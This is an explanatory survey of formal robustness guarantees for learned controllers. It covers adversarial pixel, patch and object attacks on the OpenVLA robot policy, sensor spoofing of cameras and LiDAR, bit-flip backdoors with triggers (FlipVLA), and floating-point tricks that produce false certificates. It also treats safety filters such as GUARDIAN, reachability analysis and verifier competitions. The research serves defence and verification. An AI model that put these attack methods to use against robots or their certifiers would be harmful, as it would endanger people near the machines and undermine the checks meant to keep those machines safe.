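# Formal robustness guarantees for the sensor inputs of learned controllers

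## What a guarantee about sensor input says

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, using data from the machine's sensors. Anyone who can alter that data can alter what the machine does, and a sticker in view of the camera or a faint change to its pixels may be enough. Researchers attack controllers to see how they fail, and they also prove guarantees, called certificates, that the controller's output, or the whole machine, will stay within bounds if the input changes by no more than a stated limit. The proof does not keep an attacker within that limit, so something else in the system has to.

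### The OpenVLA figure

OpenVLA is a publicly available robot policy with seven billion parameters. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. Tai (2026) reports in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* that OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate, falls from 95% to under 5% when an attacker shifts each colour value in the image by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 (written as 16/255).

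Tai credits the number to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), where it does not appear. Wang and colleagues tested patches, image regions whose pixels the attacker may set to anything, and their OpenVLA had a 23.5% failure rate, or about 77% success, with no attack. The other two works that Tai cites do not contain the figure either. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested patches, several kinds of noise and altered instructions. *Explainable Adversarial-Robust Vision-Language-Action Model for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports errors in the predicted action and leaves simulated tasks to future work. Tai did run his own small test, with six episodes per setting on one group of LIBERO tasks. Success fell from 100% to 83, 67, 33 and 0% at limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

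In a larger test, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025, *ADVLA*) ran OpenVLA 500 times on each of LIBERO's four task groups. Without an attack, it failed in 23.5% of runs. The table gives its average failure rate under random noise and under changes an algorithm chose to disrupt the model.

| Largest change per colour value | Random noise | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.25% | 39.15% |
| 4/255 | 25.15% | 90.70% |
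| 8/255 | 23.93% | 100% |

The source cited for the well-known figure contains no experiment supporting it. The figure also understates the problem, because OpenVLA collapses at half the quoted limit. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. The damage comes from which change the attacker picks, so a guarantee has to cover every change within the limit, not just typical ones.

### From the scene to the policy

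The attacker in that experiment writes directly into the image after the camera has taken it. The signal passes through several earlier stages, and an attacker can change something different at each one.

An attacker can add an object to the scene. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a single textured sphere 3 cm across lowered the success rates of two robot policies by 31 to 40 percentage points on average. An attacker can also stick or print a pattern on the surface of something already in the scene. Wang and colleagues put one of their patches in front of a real robot arm and reached an attack success rate above 43% over 100 trials. Other attacks use the medium, the open space that light, laser pulses or radio waves cross on their way to the sensor. An attacker can project an image onto an object, shine a laser at a traffic light, or send false echoes to a radar or to a LiDAR, a sensor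 that measures distance by timing laser pulses.

Attackers can also interfere with the sensor hardware. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in security research), describe sound that disturbs a camera's movable lens and flickering light that puts stripes in the image of any camera that reads its picture line by line. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), lists electromagnetic interference against LiDAR. An attacker with access to the data after it leaves the sensor can set pixels at will, or hide a picture that appears only when software shrinks the image to the size the network expects.

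In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker flips individual bits in a robot policy's stored parameters. The altered policies succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs when a trigger was present, but their success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on clean inputs and at most 6 points when a distractor replaced the trigger. No guarantee about sensor input covers this attack, because the proof applies to the network before the bits were flipped.

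### What makes an attack cheap

Kühr and colleagues find that attacks on the later stages of a camera's pipeline generally do more harm and are harder to carry out. They rate feasibility under ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, by the attacker's expertise, equipment, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. They interpret the window of opportunity as the distance from which the attack works. For learned controllers it is convenient to regroup these four factors as money, access and skill, and to add conspicuousness.

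Attacks are rarely too expensive to carry out. Zhang, Tao and colleagues estimate that computing one adversarial patch against OpenVLA takes about 15 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each step of their own pixel attack took 0.06 seconds.

An attacker's access has two parts. The first is knowledge of the network. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate which change does the most damage, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), patches from black-box attackers caused failure in 17.4% of cases, and patches from white-box attackers in 94.5%. Keeping a policy's parameters secret protects it less than this gap suggests, because many policies are trained from the same public parameters. Wang and colleagues computed a patch on the base version of OpenVLA, using real-world images, and it made all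 four versions trained for LIBERO fail in every run. The second part is physical or digital access to the inputs. An attacker who is briefly in the room can place a sphere on a table, but changing pixels requires access to the machine's image stream.

The skill an attack requires varies just as widely. Kühr and colleagues rate blinding a camera with a bright light as needing standard equipment and little expertise, while tampering with the cable between camera and computer needs custom-built devices and a team of experts. Attacks also differ in how conspicuous they are. A bystander can see a colourful patch or a sphere, though they may take it for clutter, but will probably never notice a pixel change of 4/255.

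An attack is easy to carry out if it needs little money, no access to the machine's computers, no specialist, and nothing that a passer-by would remove. The sphere and the sticker meet these conditions once someone has computed the pattern. The pixel attack on OpenVLA costs little and is hard to notice, but it requires access to the machine's computers.

### The form of a certificate

To state a guarantee one needs a few terms. The state is the true condition of the controlled system, such as its position, heading and speed. An observation, x, is what the sensors deliver to the controller at one moment, and the policy, π, is the learned function that turns observations into actions. An action changes the state, which changes the next observation, and this cycle is the closed loop. The perturbation set, S(x), contains all the altered observations that the attacker may choose from when the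 true observation is x. A certificate is a proof of a statement with this form:

for every x′ in S(x), the property P holds for π(x′).

P might be "the action differs from the unattacked action by less than 1 cm" or "the car does not leave its lane". The most common choices of S(x) use a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

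The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders. OpenVLA's input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 16/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.06 and an ℓ2 size of 24, while turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of 1.7. A sticker is large by either norm, so a certificate for small norm-bounded changes does not cover it, and certificates against patches need their own perturbation set. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) make the same point about attacks in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, where they use pixel limits as a worst-case diagnostic of how much a policy depends on fine visual detail, not as a model of printed stickers.

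The phrase "robust to sensor attacks" conflates how much an attacker can alter the input, how much the output then changes, and whether the machine stays safe. Certificates cover the output and safety. They assume how much the input can be altered, and S(x) expresses this assumption.

A false sensor reading can have a larger physical effect than the input alone would suggest, because the vehicle's prediction software can amplify it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace how sensor errors travel through a vehicle's software and stress that an error matters only if it survives long enough to change physical behaviour. Modern LiDAR hardware makes it difficult to fake an object within 5 m, which limits the direct way of forcing an emergency stop. But an attacker can fake a moving car at medium range over many successive scans. The traffic-prediction software then extrapolates the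 fake car's motion into a collision course, and the real car brakes hard.

### A braking rule with one distance reading

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. A sensor reports the distance ten times a second, and the car covers 2 m between reports. The designer assumes that every reading is within 3 m of the true distance. The rule is to brake fully, and keep braking, as soon as a reading is 30 m or less, which is the sum of these three distances.

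If the rule does not brake at some reading, that reading is above 30 m, so the true distance is above 27 m and will still be above 25 m at the next reading. If the rule brakes then, the car stops in time, and if not, the same argument applies again. A car that starts more than 25 m away therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever errors of up to 3 m an attacker chooses. The perturbation set is the 6 m interval around the true distance, and the property is "no collision".

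If the attacker adds 8 m to every reading, braking starts at a true distance of 20 to 22 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 25 to 32 km/h. If the attacker adds 4 m, some cars stop short and others hit at up to 14 km/h, depending on where the readings fall. The proof establishes nothing about attacks that add more than 3 m, including those in which the car stops in time.

The designer could assume a larger error, but the car would then brake one metre earlier for each metre of assumed error. An attacker can also subtract 50 m from every reading, which makes the car brake hard while the obstacle is still 80 m away. The car does not hit the obstacle, so the property still holds, but the proof does not cover a collision with the vehicle behind.

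If a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, the argument must also show that the estimate stays within 3 m of the true distance for every image in S(x). This would follow, for instance, if the network errs by at most 1 m on unaltered images and a certificate shows that no allowed alteration moves its estimate by more than 2 m. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a certificate for predictions with a proof about the controller in this way for adaptive vehicle control, because earlier certificates for predictions were separate from the control systems that used them. The 3 m bound has to hold at every moment of the drive. An attack that changes one action also changes which images come next, so certifying a set of recorded images does not certify the closed loop.

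### Testing against attacks, and proving

A successful attack disproves a property by finding one x′ in S(x) that violates it, but a failed attack doesn't prove the property holds, since some other x′ may violate it. Trinh and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, which succeeded in 96.5% of unattacked runs. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack that takes a single calculated step reduced the success rate to 83.5%, while one that takes ten smaller steps reduced it to 18.2%. Testing only the single-step attack would have made the model seem fairly robust. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a similarly wide gap between two methods for freezing OpenVLA's arm, which succeeded 17% and 95% of the time.

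Defences that rest on tests have the same weakness. Trinh and colleagues studied a policy that writes out a plan before it moves, and built a check that compares the plan with the action. The check was close to perfect against simple corruption, scoring 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.493 once the attacker optimised against the check as well. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a detector raised OpenVLA's success rate under three patch attacks from 0–7% to 42–73%. That is a large gain, but it leaves open how well the detector would work against other attacks.

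A certificate covers all of S(x) at once. One way to obtain it is bound propagation, which carries limits on the input through the network layer by layer. A policy may be robust even when no certificate is found, because the method may be too coarse to prove it. Trinh and colleagues say they measure attacks because certified defences are typically loose for the attention-heavy networks inside modern robot policies.

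Some certificates are deterministic and always hold if their assumptions do, while others are probabilistic. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and studies how the outputs spread, usually estimates that spread from a finite sample, so a certificate can be wrong by chance. Even a small error rate adds up in a controller that runs continuously. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the controller issues ten a second, an hour of operation could produce 36 wrong ones. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate in that hour below 0.1%, each one would need an error rate of about 3 in 100 million, by the simplest calculation.

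### True guarantees that are too weak

A proof can be correct but useless. OpenVLA picks each component of its action from 256 steps between a fixed minimum and maximum, so its action lies within those bounds for every possible image. That is a valid certificate for the largest possible perturbation set, but it would still hold if the robot smashed the bowl. A proof's perturbation limit can also be too small to matter, such as 1/255 when the attacker can manage 8/255. In the braking example, assuming errors of 500 m would make the car safe, but it would brake at the first reading on almost any road.

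Tai's theorem, which covers all policies of OpenVLA's type, has the same problem. It limits the sum of two quantities. The first is how much information a policy's action carries about the expert's correct action. The second is how much the action under attack still carries about the unattacked one, minus what the action carries about the perturbation. The sum cannot exceed a budget that depends only on the task and the attack, because processing a signal cannot add information to it. At 8/255, OpenVLA's measured sum is about 8 nats (a unit of information, roughly 1.4 bits) and the budget is about 3,900. That is proportionally like proving that the car above, which needs 25 m to stop, will stop within 12 km. Tai also derives a tighter budget of 86 to 142 nats, but its value depends on the particular image encoder, the defence and the size of the attack, so it no longer applies to every policy.

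## A taxiing aircraft: bounding every small pixel change

The braking car was safe only if its distance estimate stayed within 3 m of the truth for every allowed image. An aircraft that taxis by camera has the same difficulty, and researchers have produced a proof for it that covers every step from the pixels to the steering. The aircraft rolls along a runway at 5 m/s. Ten times a second, a neural network called the estimator receives a camera image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple rule then steers back towards the centreline. An attacker who changes the pixels slightly can make the estimate wrong, so that the rule steers the aircraft off the runway.

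*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) adds a safety filter between the steering rule and the wheels. A safety filter replaces any proposed action that could take the system out of a safe set of states. This one is proven to keep the aircraft on the runway if the attacker changes no pixel by more than a limit ε and two further assumptions hold.

### Carrying bounds through a network

The filter needs guaranteed limits on the estimator's output for every image the attacker could have started from. Bound propagation supplies them. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

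f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −0.5 and 0.5.

The version that needs the least computation carries an interval through each operation. The first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 and 1.5. This bound is correct but loose, because reaching 1.5 would require x to be 0.5 in the first term and at most 0 in the second. The interval calculation does not account for both terms having the same x.

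Linear relaxation does keep track of it, by bounding each term with straight lines in x. Since x + 1 is never negative here, the first term is simply x + 1. The second has a kink at zero, so the method encloses it between two lines. The upper line, 0.5x + 0.25, joins the two ends of its graph, and the lower line is x itself. Subtracting gives

(x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) ≤ f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − x.

The right side is 1 and the left side is at least 0.5, so f lies in [0.5, 1]. This is also the true range, because f equals 1 + x for negative x and 1 for positive x.

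The lower line could have had any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1.5, no better than plain intervals, and a slope of 0.5 gives 1.25. The choice matters a lot in a deep network, so the widely used α-CROWN algorithm searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. GUARDIAN uses the older, simpler CROWN, which applies the same idea layer by layer, with one variable per pixel instead of a single x.

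Straight-line bounds can be too loose. For g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.25) on the same interval, the best choice of slope gives an upper bound of 0.375, but the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the interval at zero makes the bound exact. For negative x both terms are zero, and for positive x the first ReLU is linear, so the relaxation gives 0.25. This method is called branch and bound. Each split fixes one ReLU on one side of its kink, and in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every split.

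### From an altered image to a set of possible positions

The filter receives only the altered image. If the attacker changed each pixel by at most ε, each original pixel lies within ε of the received one, so the original image lies in a box around the altered image. Bound propagation over this box gives limits on the estimate that the original image would have produced.

Even that estimate would not be exactly right, because the network's output has errors on unaltered images too. Rober and colleagues therefore widen the limits on both sides by the estimator's largest error, which they propose to determine by calibration after training. For example, if the limits on the distance from the centreline are 6.5 and 8.5 m and the largest error is 0.5 m, the true distance is between 6 and 9 m. Doing the same for the heading gives a set of possible true states.

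This set contains the true state only if the largest error and the limit ε both hold. The largest error must cover every runway image the aircraft will meet, but calibration covers only the conditions someone tested. The attacker must stay within ε, but nothing in the filter enforces this. Pixel limits also miss most physical changes, such as a tilted camera. The limit applies to the shrunken image, so its effect on the camera image depends on the shrinking software. If the software averages blocks of camera pixels, a limit of 0.02 would let an attacker set 2% of the pixels in each block to any value. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, the attacker can hide a whole picture in the kept pixels.

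### Which states are still safe

An aircraft can be on the runway and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Suppose the runway edge is 10 m from the centreline, and the aircraft is 9 m from the centreline and heading outwards at 20°. At the model's sharpest steering angle of 12°, its turning circle has a radius of about 23.5 m, so it moves another 1.4 m outwards before it runs parallel to the edge. Starting from 8 m, it would stay on the runway with about 0.6 m to spare.

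Reachability analysis works out this margin for every state. Let c(x) be the distance from state x to the nearer runway edge, negative once the aircraft has left the runway. The calculation starts at the final moment, where the value V(x) is simply c(x), and steps backwards in time:

V(x) now = the smaller of c(x) and max over steering, min over disturbances, of V(next state) one step later.

After enough steps, V(x) settles at the smallest margin the aircraft will ever have if it steers as well as possible from x under worst-case wind and modelling errors. Without disturbances, V is 0.6 for the aircraft at 8 m and −0.4 for the one at 9 m. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. A computer calculates V once, before the aircraft moves, and stores it as a table.

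An ordinary reachability filter looks up V for the state the aircraft will reach under the proposed steering angle and overrides the angle if V would turn negative. But the formula picks the best steering for each state separately, so it works only if the controller knows the state, which an attack on the camera prevents.

### One steering command for the whole set

GUARDIAN's filter checks the proposed steering angle against every state in the set and every disturbance. If V stays at or above zero in the worst case, the filter accepts the angle. Otherwise it chooses the angle with the best worst case.

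The worst case may still be negative after that choice. In the example above, with every possible state heading outwards at 20°, the set runs from 6 to 9 m, and no action can keep the aircraft safe from positions beyond about 8.6 m. Rober and colleagues prove that the aircraft still remains safe under two assumptions.

The common-direction assumption requires V to vary smoothly at the edge of the safe set. It also requires that, for any convex group of states near the edge, there is a single steering direction that does not lower V for any of them, whatever the disturbance. Whether the assumption holds depends on the aircraft and the runway but not on the camera, so engineers can check it in advance.

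The small-set assumption requires the attack and the estimator's error to be small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, each possible state is either near the edge of the safe set or stays safe for one more step under any steering. The states that some steering could make unsafe within one step must also fit into a single convex group near the edge. How far an attack spreads the possible states depends on the image, so the system has to check this assumption while it runs.

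The proof works one time step at a time. Suppose the true state is safe now. Then some steering angle keeps it safe, though the filter cannot determine which one without the true state. By the common-direction assumption, no endangered state in the set gets worse as the aircraft steers further in one direction, say to the right. The filter therefore steers fully right, which is at least as far right as the unknown safe angle, so the true state does at least as well as under that angle and is still safe at the next step. The proof can ignore the lost positions beyond 8.6 m, because an aircraft that has been safe up to now cannot be in one of them.

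This argument fails if the set includes states near both edges of the runway. Some of those states require a right turn and others a left turn, and no controller that receives only this image could handle both. The small-set assumption rules out this case. Rober and colleagues describe no fallback for when the check fails, and their model makes one hard to add because it fixes the aircraft's speed at 5 m/s, so the aircraft cannot stop. The proof also covers only systems that have one control input or that engineers can split into parts with one input each.

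### What the simulations add

Rober and colleagues test the filter on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, using a white-box attack that takes many small calculated steps. The pixel limit is ε = 0.021, about 5/255, slightly more than the 4/255 at which OpenVLA failed in most runs. From the same starting point, the aircraft leaves the runway without the filter and stays within 10 m of the centreline with it. At 233 to 236 m along the runway, the set of possible states extends beyond the safe set, as in the example, and the filter commands a full right turn. Each filter step takes 0.032 s on a desktop processor, about a third of the 0.1 s available.

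They also simulate 100,000 further trajectories, all of which stay on the runway. Each begins at a different state within the initial set and meets different random disturbances, but all share the same sequence of altered images and steering commands. The simulations test whether the filter protects every true state possible under one attack, as the theorem guarantees, but they don't test other attacks or worst-case disturbances.

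A second experiment shows that the damage an attack does depends on where the vehicle is. A simulated vehicle estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks, and the attacker can falsify each distance by up to 0.05. The attack does moderate damage when the landmarks form a square and much more when most of them lie along one diagonal, because the distances then contain little information about movement across that diagonal. The set of possible states grows there, and the filter keeps the vehicle further from the boundary. An ordinary reachability filter, which treats the estimate as exact, lets some vehicles leave the safe area.

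The main alternative to reachability is a filter built on a barrier function, a formula that is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter permits only actions that keep the formula's value from falling too fast as it approaches zero. Rober and colleagues compare GUARDIAN with three versions of this filter that allow for measurement error, on a toy system that moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1. The same measurement error leaves far more uncertainty about position near the lower end. With an error of up to 0.1, a reading of −0.95 leaves a range of possible positions about 0.8 wide, compared with about 0.04 for a reading of 0.95.

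At that error, one version keeps equally far from both ends because it assumes the same maximum error everywhere. A second uses GUARDIAN's own bounds on the state but is still more cautious. The third, which adapts its caution, crosses the lower limit. When the error doubles to 0.2, no barrier function of the second type exists, and the other two guarantee only a region larger than the safe one. GUARDIAN's guarantee holds on this system as long as the possible positions do not reach both ends at once. The comparison helps explain the mechanism, but it rests on a single one-dimensional system, and the three rival methods were not designed for attacks.

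### Proving a fixed controller safe in advance

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, also study a taxiing aircraft, but they verify the steering rule before the aircraft moves rather than intervening while it runs. Because the rule is fixed, they don't have to choose an action without knowing the state. They combine the rule, the camera and the estimator into one system whose only outside inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error, and they let an imagined adversary choose both. Standard reachability software can then compute V by optimizing only over the adversary's choices.

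They assume that the estimate equals the true state plus a bounded error. To choose the bound, they ran the estimator on a test set of simulated runway images and took the value that covers a given share of the errors. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from its starting position with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7% the original steering rule was unsafe, and they used the same calculation to find safe gains for it. Each value function took at most 2 s to compute on a graphics card.

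The 99.68% is the share of test images whose error falls within the bound, not the probability that the aircraft stays safe. About one image in 300 falls outside it, which at ten images a second would mean roughly one every half minute if errors were independent. Such an image does not put the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer applies. The test images are also ordinary ones, and an attacker can cause larger errors than any of them do. Rober and colleagues address this by recomputing the bound for each image. They add that Lin's method needs a model of the entire control loop, which is hard to obtain for complicated systems.

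Lin and colleagues also compared their reachability calculation with random testing, using a simulated rover that navigates between obstacles with a growing error in its position. They ran 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each point on a grid of starting states. The results had settled after a tenth of the samples, so more sampling would hardly have helped. The tests still missed many unsafe states that the calculation identified, some of them with a concrete sequence of errors that leads to a collision.

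Their method is also tighter than the usual one, which tracks a box or similar simple shape of possible states forward in time and loses a little precision at every step. On a simplified rover with a neural-network controller, NNV 2.0, a popular tool of that kind, flagged a region of potentially unsafe states 1.9 times as large as theirs over 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 s.

The method is limited by its grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 grid points for each of its three state variables, the taxiing aircraft needs about a million points. The rover calculation has four dimensions, counting time, and 100 million points. Bounding the rover's network at all of them took about 30 minutes on a current graphics card. A drone with twelve state variables (position, speed, orientation and rotation) would need about 10²⁴ points. GUARDIAN has the same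 limit because it computes V in the same way. Rober and colleagues avoid it for their landmark vehicle, which has four state variables, by treating the two directions of movement separately.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Verification for camera inputs has its own limit, and the best picture of it comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the 2025 tasks included networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics cards.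 The table gives its results on five groups of tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor images, camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
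| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The number of parameters explains little of this. Robustness to camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre is easy to verify even for a network with millions of parameters, because such movements hardly change the image. The taxiing controller comes from the same earlier work as GUARDIAN's estimator. It has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for the surroundings, because a second network replaces the camera and generates the image from them. A proof over these four inputs covers the images that this second network can generate, not arbitrary changes to 128 pixels.

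Large robot policies are far beyond what these methods can verify. OpenVLA has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest photograph classifier in the table. It is built on transformers, and the competition's two image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, with a pixel limit of 1/255. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first again, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

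Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, which is a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by a reduction from 3-SAT, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes at least one condition true in every clause.

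Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes a 3-SAT problem, a list of clauses that each need at least one of three conditions to hold, in a network with four ReLUs per clause. Three of them add 1/3 for each condition that holds, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each one beyond the first, so a clause contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and nothing otherwise. Inputs between true and false never give a higher output than inputs that are exactly true or false, so with m clauses the output reaches m/3 only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The ReLUs cause the difficulty, because without them the question becomes a linear programme (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026), which computers can solve efficiently.

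Soltanalian shows that the hard cases do not depend on rare alignments of weights, since adding a little random noise to every weight does not make them easy. No exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Branch and bound can take exponential time, but NP-completeness does not prove that every exact verifier must. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 100 networks that encoded 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

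GUARDIAN needs correct bounds but not the tightest ones, so it avoids exact verification and uses CROWN, which computes bounds in polynomial time. However, loose bounds enlarge the set of possible states, so the filter overrides the steering more often than necessary and the small-set assumption fails sooner.

### When the hardware rounds

Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact. Processors round every result, usually to about seven significant digits, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

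*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic can produce false certificates. Murray attacks a certifier for image classifiers that uses a sensitivity constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the scores of the top class and any other can shrink as the image changes. If the gap exceeds L times the size of the allowed change, no allowed change can alter the answer. He found images with false certificates on all three models he tried, even though the certifier computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. L also usually overestimates the true sensitivity, which should leave room for rounding error. On models trained in the normal way, the allowed changes in these cases had ℓ2 sizes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found no false certificates at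 the sizes people use in practice, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

Murray then altered the digit classifier. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting the million leaves zero. The altered classifier's accuracy was 98.33%, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an allowed change to the image that altered the classifier's answer. Using the same method, he found such changes for 204 certified images on a clothing classifier and 370 on a photograph classifier. His search is not exhaustive, so there may be more. Unlike in FlipVLA, the certifier here examined the altered network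 itself.

To fix this, Murray requires a larger gap between the classes. The gap must exceed L times the allowed change, plus a bound on the rounding error at the original image and another that covers the rounding error at every allowed image. His certifier rejects all the certificates he had refuted and, except on the photograph classifier, few valid ones. He verified the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it.

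Rounding also affects the competition. In 2025 some violating inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one in a million. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs, had 55 wrong answers without the tolerance and 437 with it. NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 photograph tasks, although α,β-CROWN had found violations in 29 of them. Without the tolerance, NNV had no wrong answers and ranked first on these tasks, but with it NNV had 19 wrong answers. These may have come from a method for large networks in NNV's entry that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

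Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A violating input must satisfy the input limits exactly, and it counts against another tool's proof only if it also breaks the property exactly on a fixed reference system. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on hardware details. Verifying the network exactly as a machine runs it is possible in principle but may be harder still. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that, for fixed-width arithmetic and properties stated in terms of bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

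Rober and colleagues state GUARDIAN's theorem for real numbers, so it has the same gap. The rounding error of a normally trained estimator is probably negligible beside a pixel limit of 0.021, but an operator who receives the estimator's weights from someone else would need a bound like Murray's to rely on that.

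## Game-playing agents: bounding the reward lost over a whole run

GUARDIAN can keep an aircraft on the runway because its designers have a model of how the aircraft moves. Many learned controllers have no such model. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, also called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers often study this on video games, which supply a score and can easily be run thousands of times. The agent is judged by its total reward at the end of a run, and some wrong actions don't reduce that total. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a lower limit on the total under attack. The limit holds even if the attacker watches the agent and adapts, and it requires no model of the game.

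### Certifying one decision at a time

Earlier methods certify each decision separately. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) work with an agent whose network estimates the reward that will follow each available action. Suppose a robot approaches a pedestrian, and the network estimates 10 for driving on and 7 for slowing down, so an ordinary agent drives on. Bound propagation might show that, over all true positions consistent with the received observation, the estimate for driving on could be as low as −20, while the estimate for slowing down is never below 5. Everett and colleagues' agent takes the action with the highest worst-case estimate, so it slows down.

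GUARDIAN's filter uses the same rule but takes its values from a model of the aircraft instead of from the network. Kumar and colleagues object that such a certificate bounds only the network's estimate, so the reward the agent actually collects can be lower than the bound if the estimate is wrong.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, certify that the action at a given step stays the same for every allowed change to the observation. If this holds at every step, an attack changes neither the run nor its total reward.

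A single failed step breaks this argument. Suppose the certificate holds at 99 steps of a 100-step game and fails at step 30. If the attacker changes the action there, the game enters a state the original run never reached, and the certificates for steps 31 to 100 concern observations the agent no longer receives. Only the reward from the first 29 steps remains certain. Bounding the rest would require following every action the attacker could force at every uncertain step. With three possible actions and 20 uncertain steps, that makes about 3.5 billion runs. Failed steps are also hard to avoid. If each step independently had a 99% chance of a valid certificate, only 37% of runs would have one at all 100 steps.

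Requiring that a perturbed observation never change the action is also stricter than necessary. In Pong, the paddle's movement matters when the ball is close but hardly at all when the ball is flying away. If the action is continuous, such as an acceleration, the requirement is unworkable, because almost any change to the observation alters the action slightly.

### Why no policy may be best under attack

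Zhang, Chen and colleagues also gave the attacked agent a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The adversarial version adds an attacker who shows the agent a false state s′, chosen from the perturbation set of the true state s. The game itself continues from s. For a fixed policy one can compute the damage from the strongest attack by repeating this update until the values settle:

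V(s) = min over allowed s′ of the average of [reward + γ · V(next state)], where the policy acts on s′.

The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

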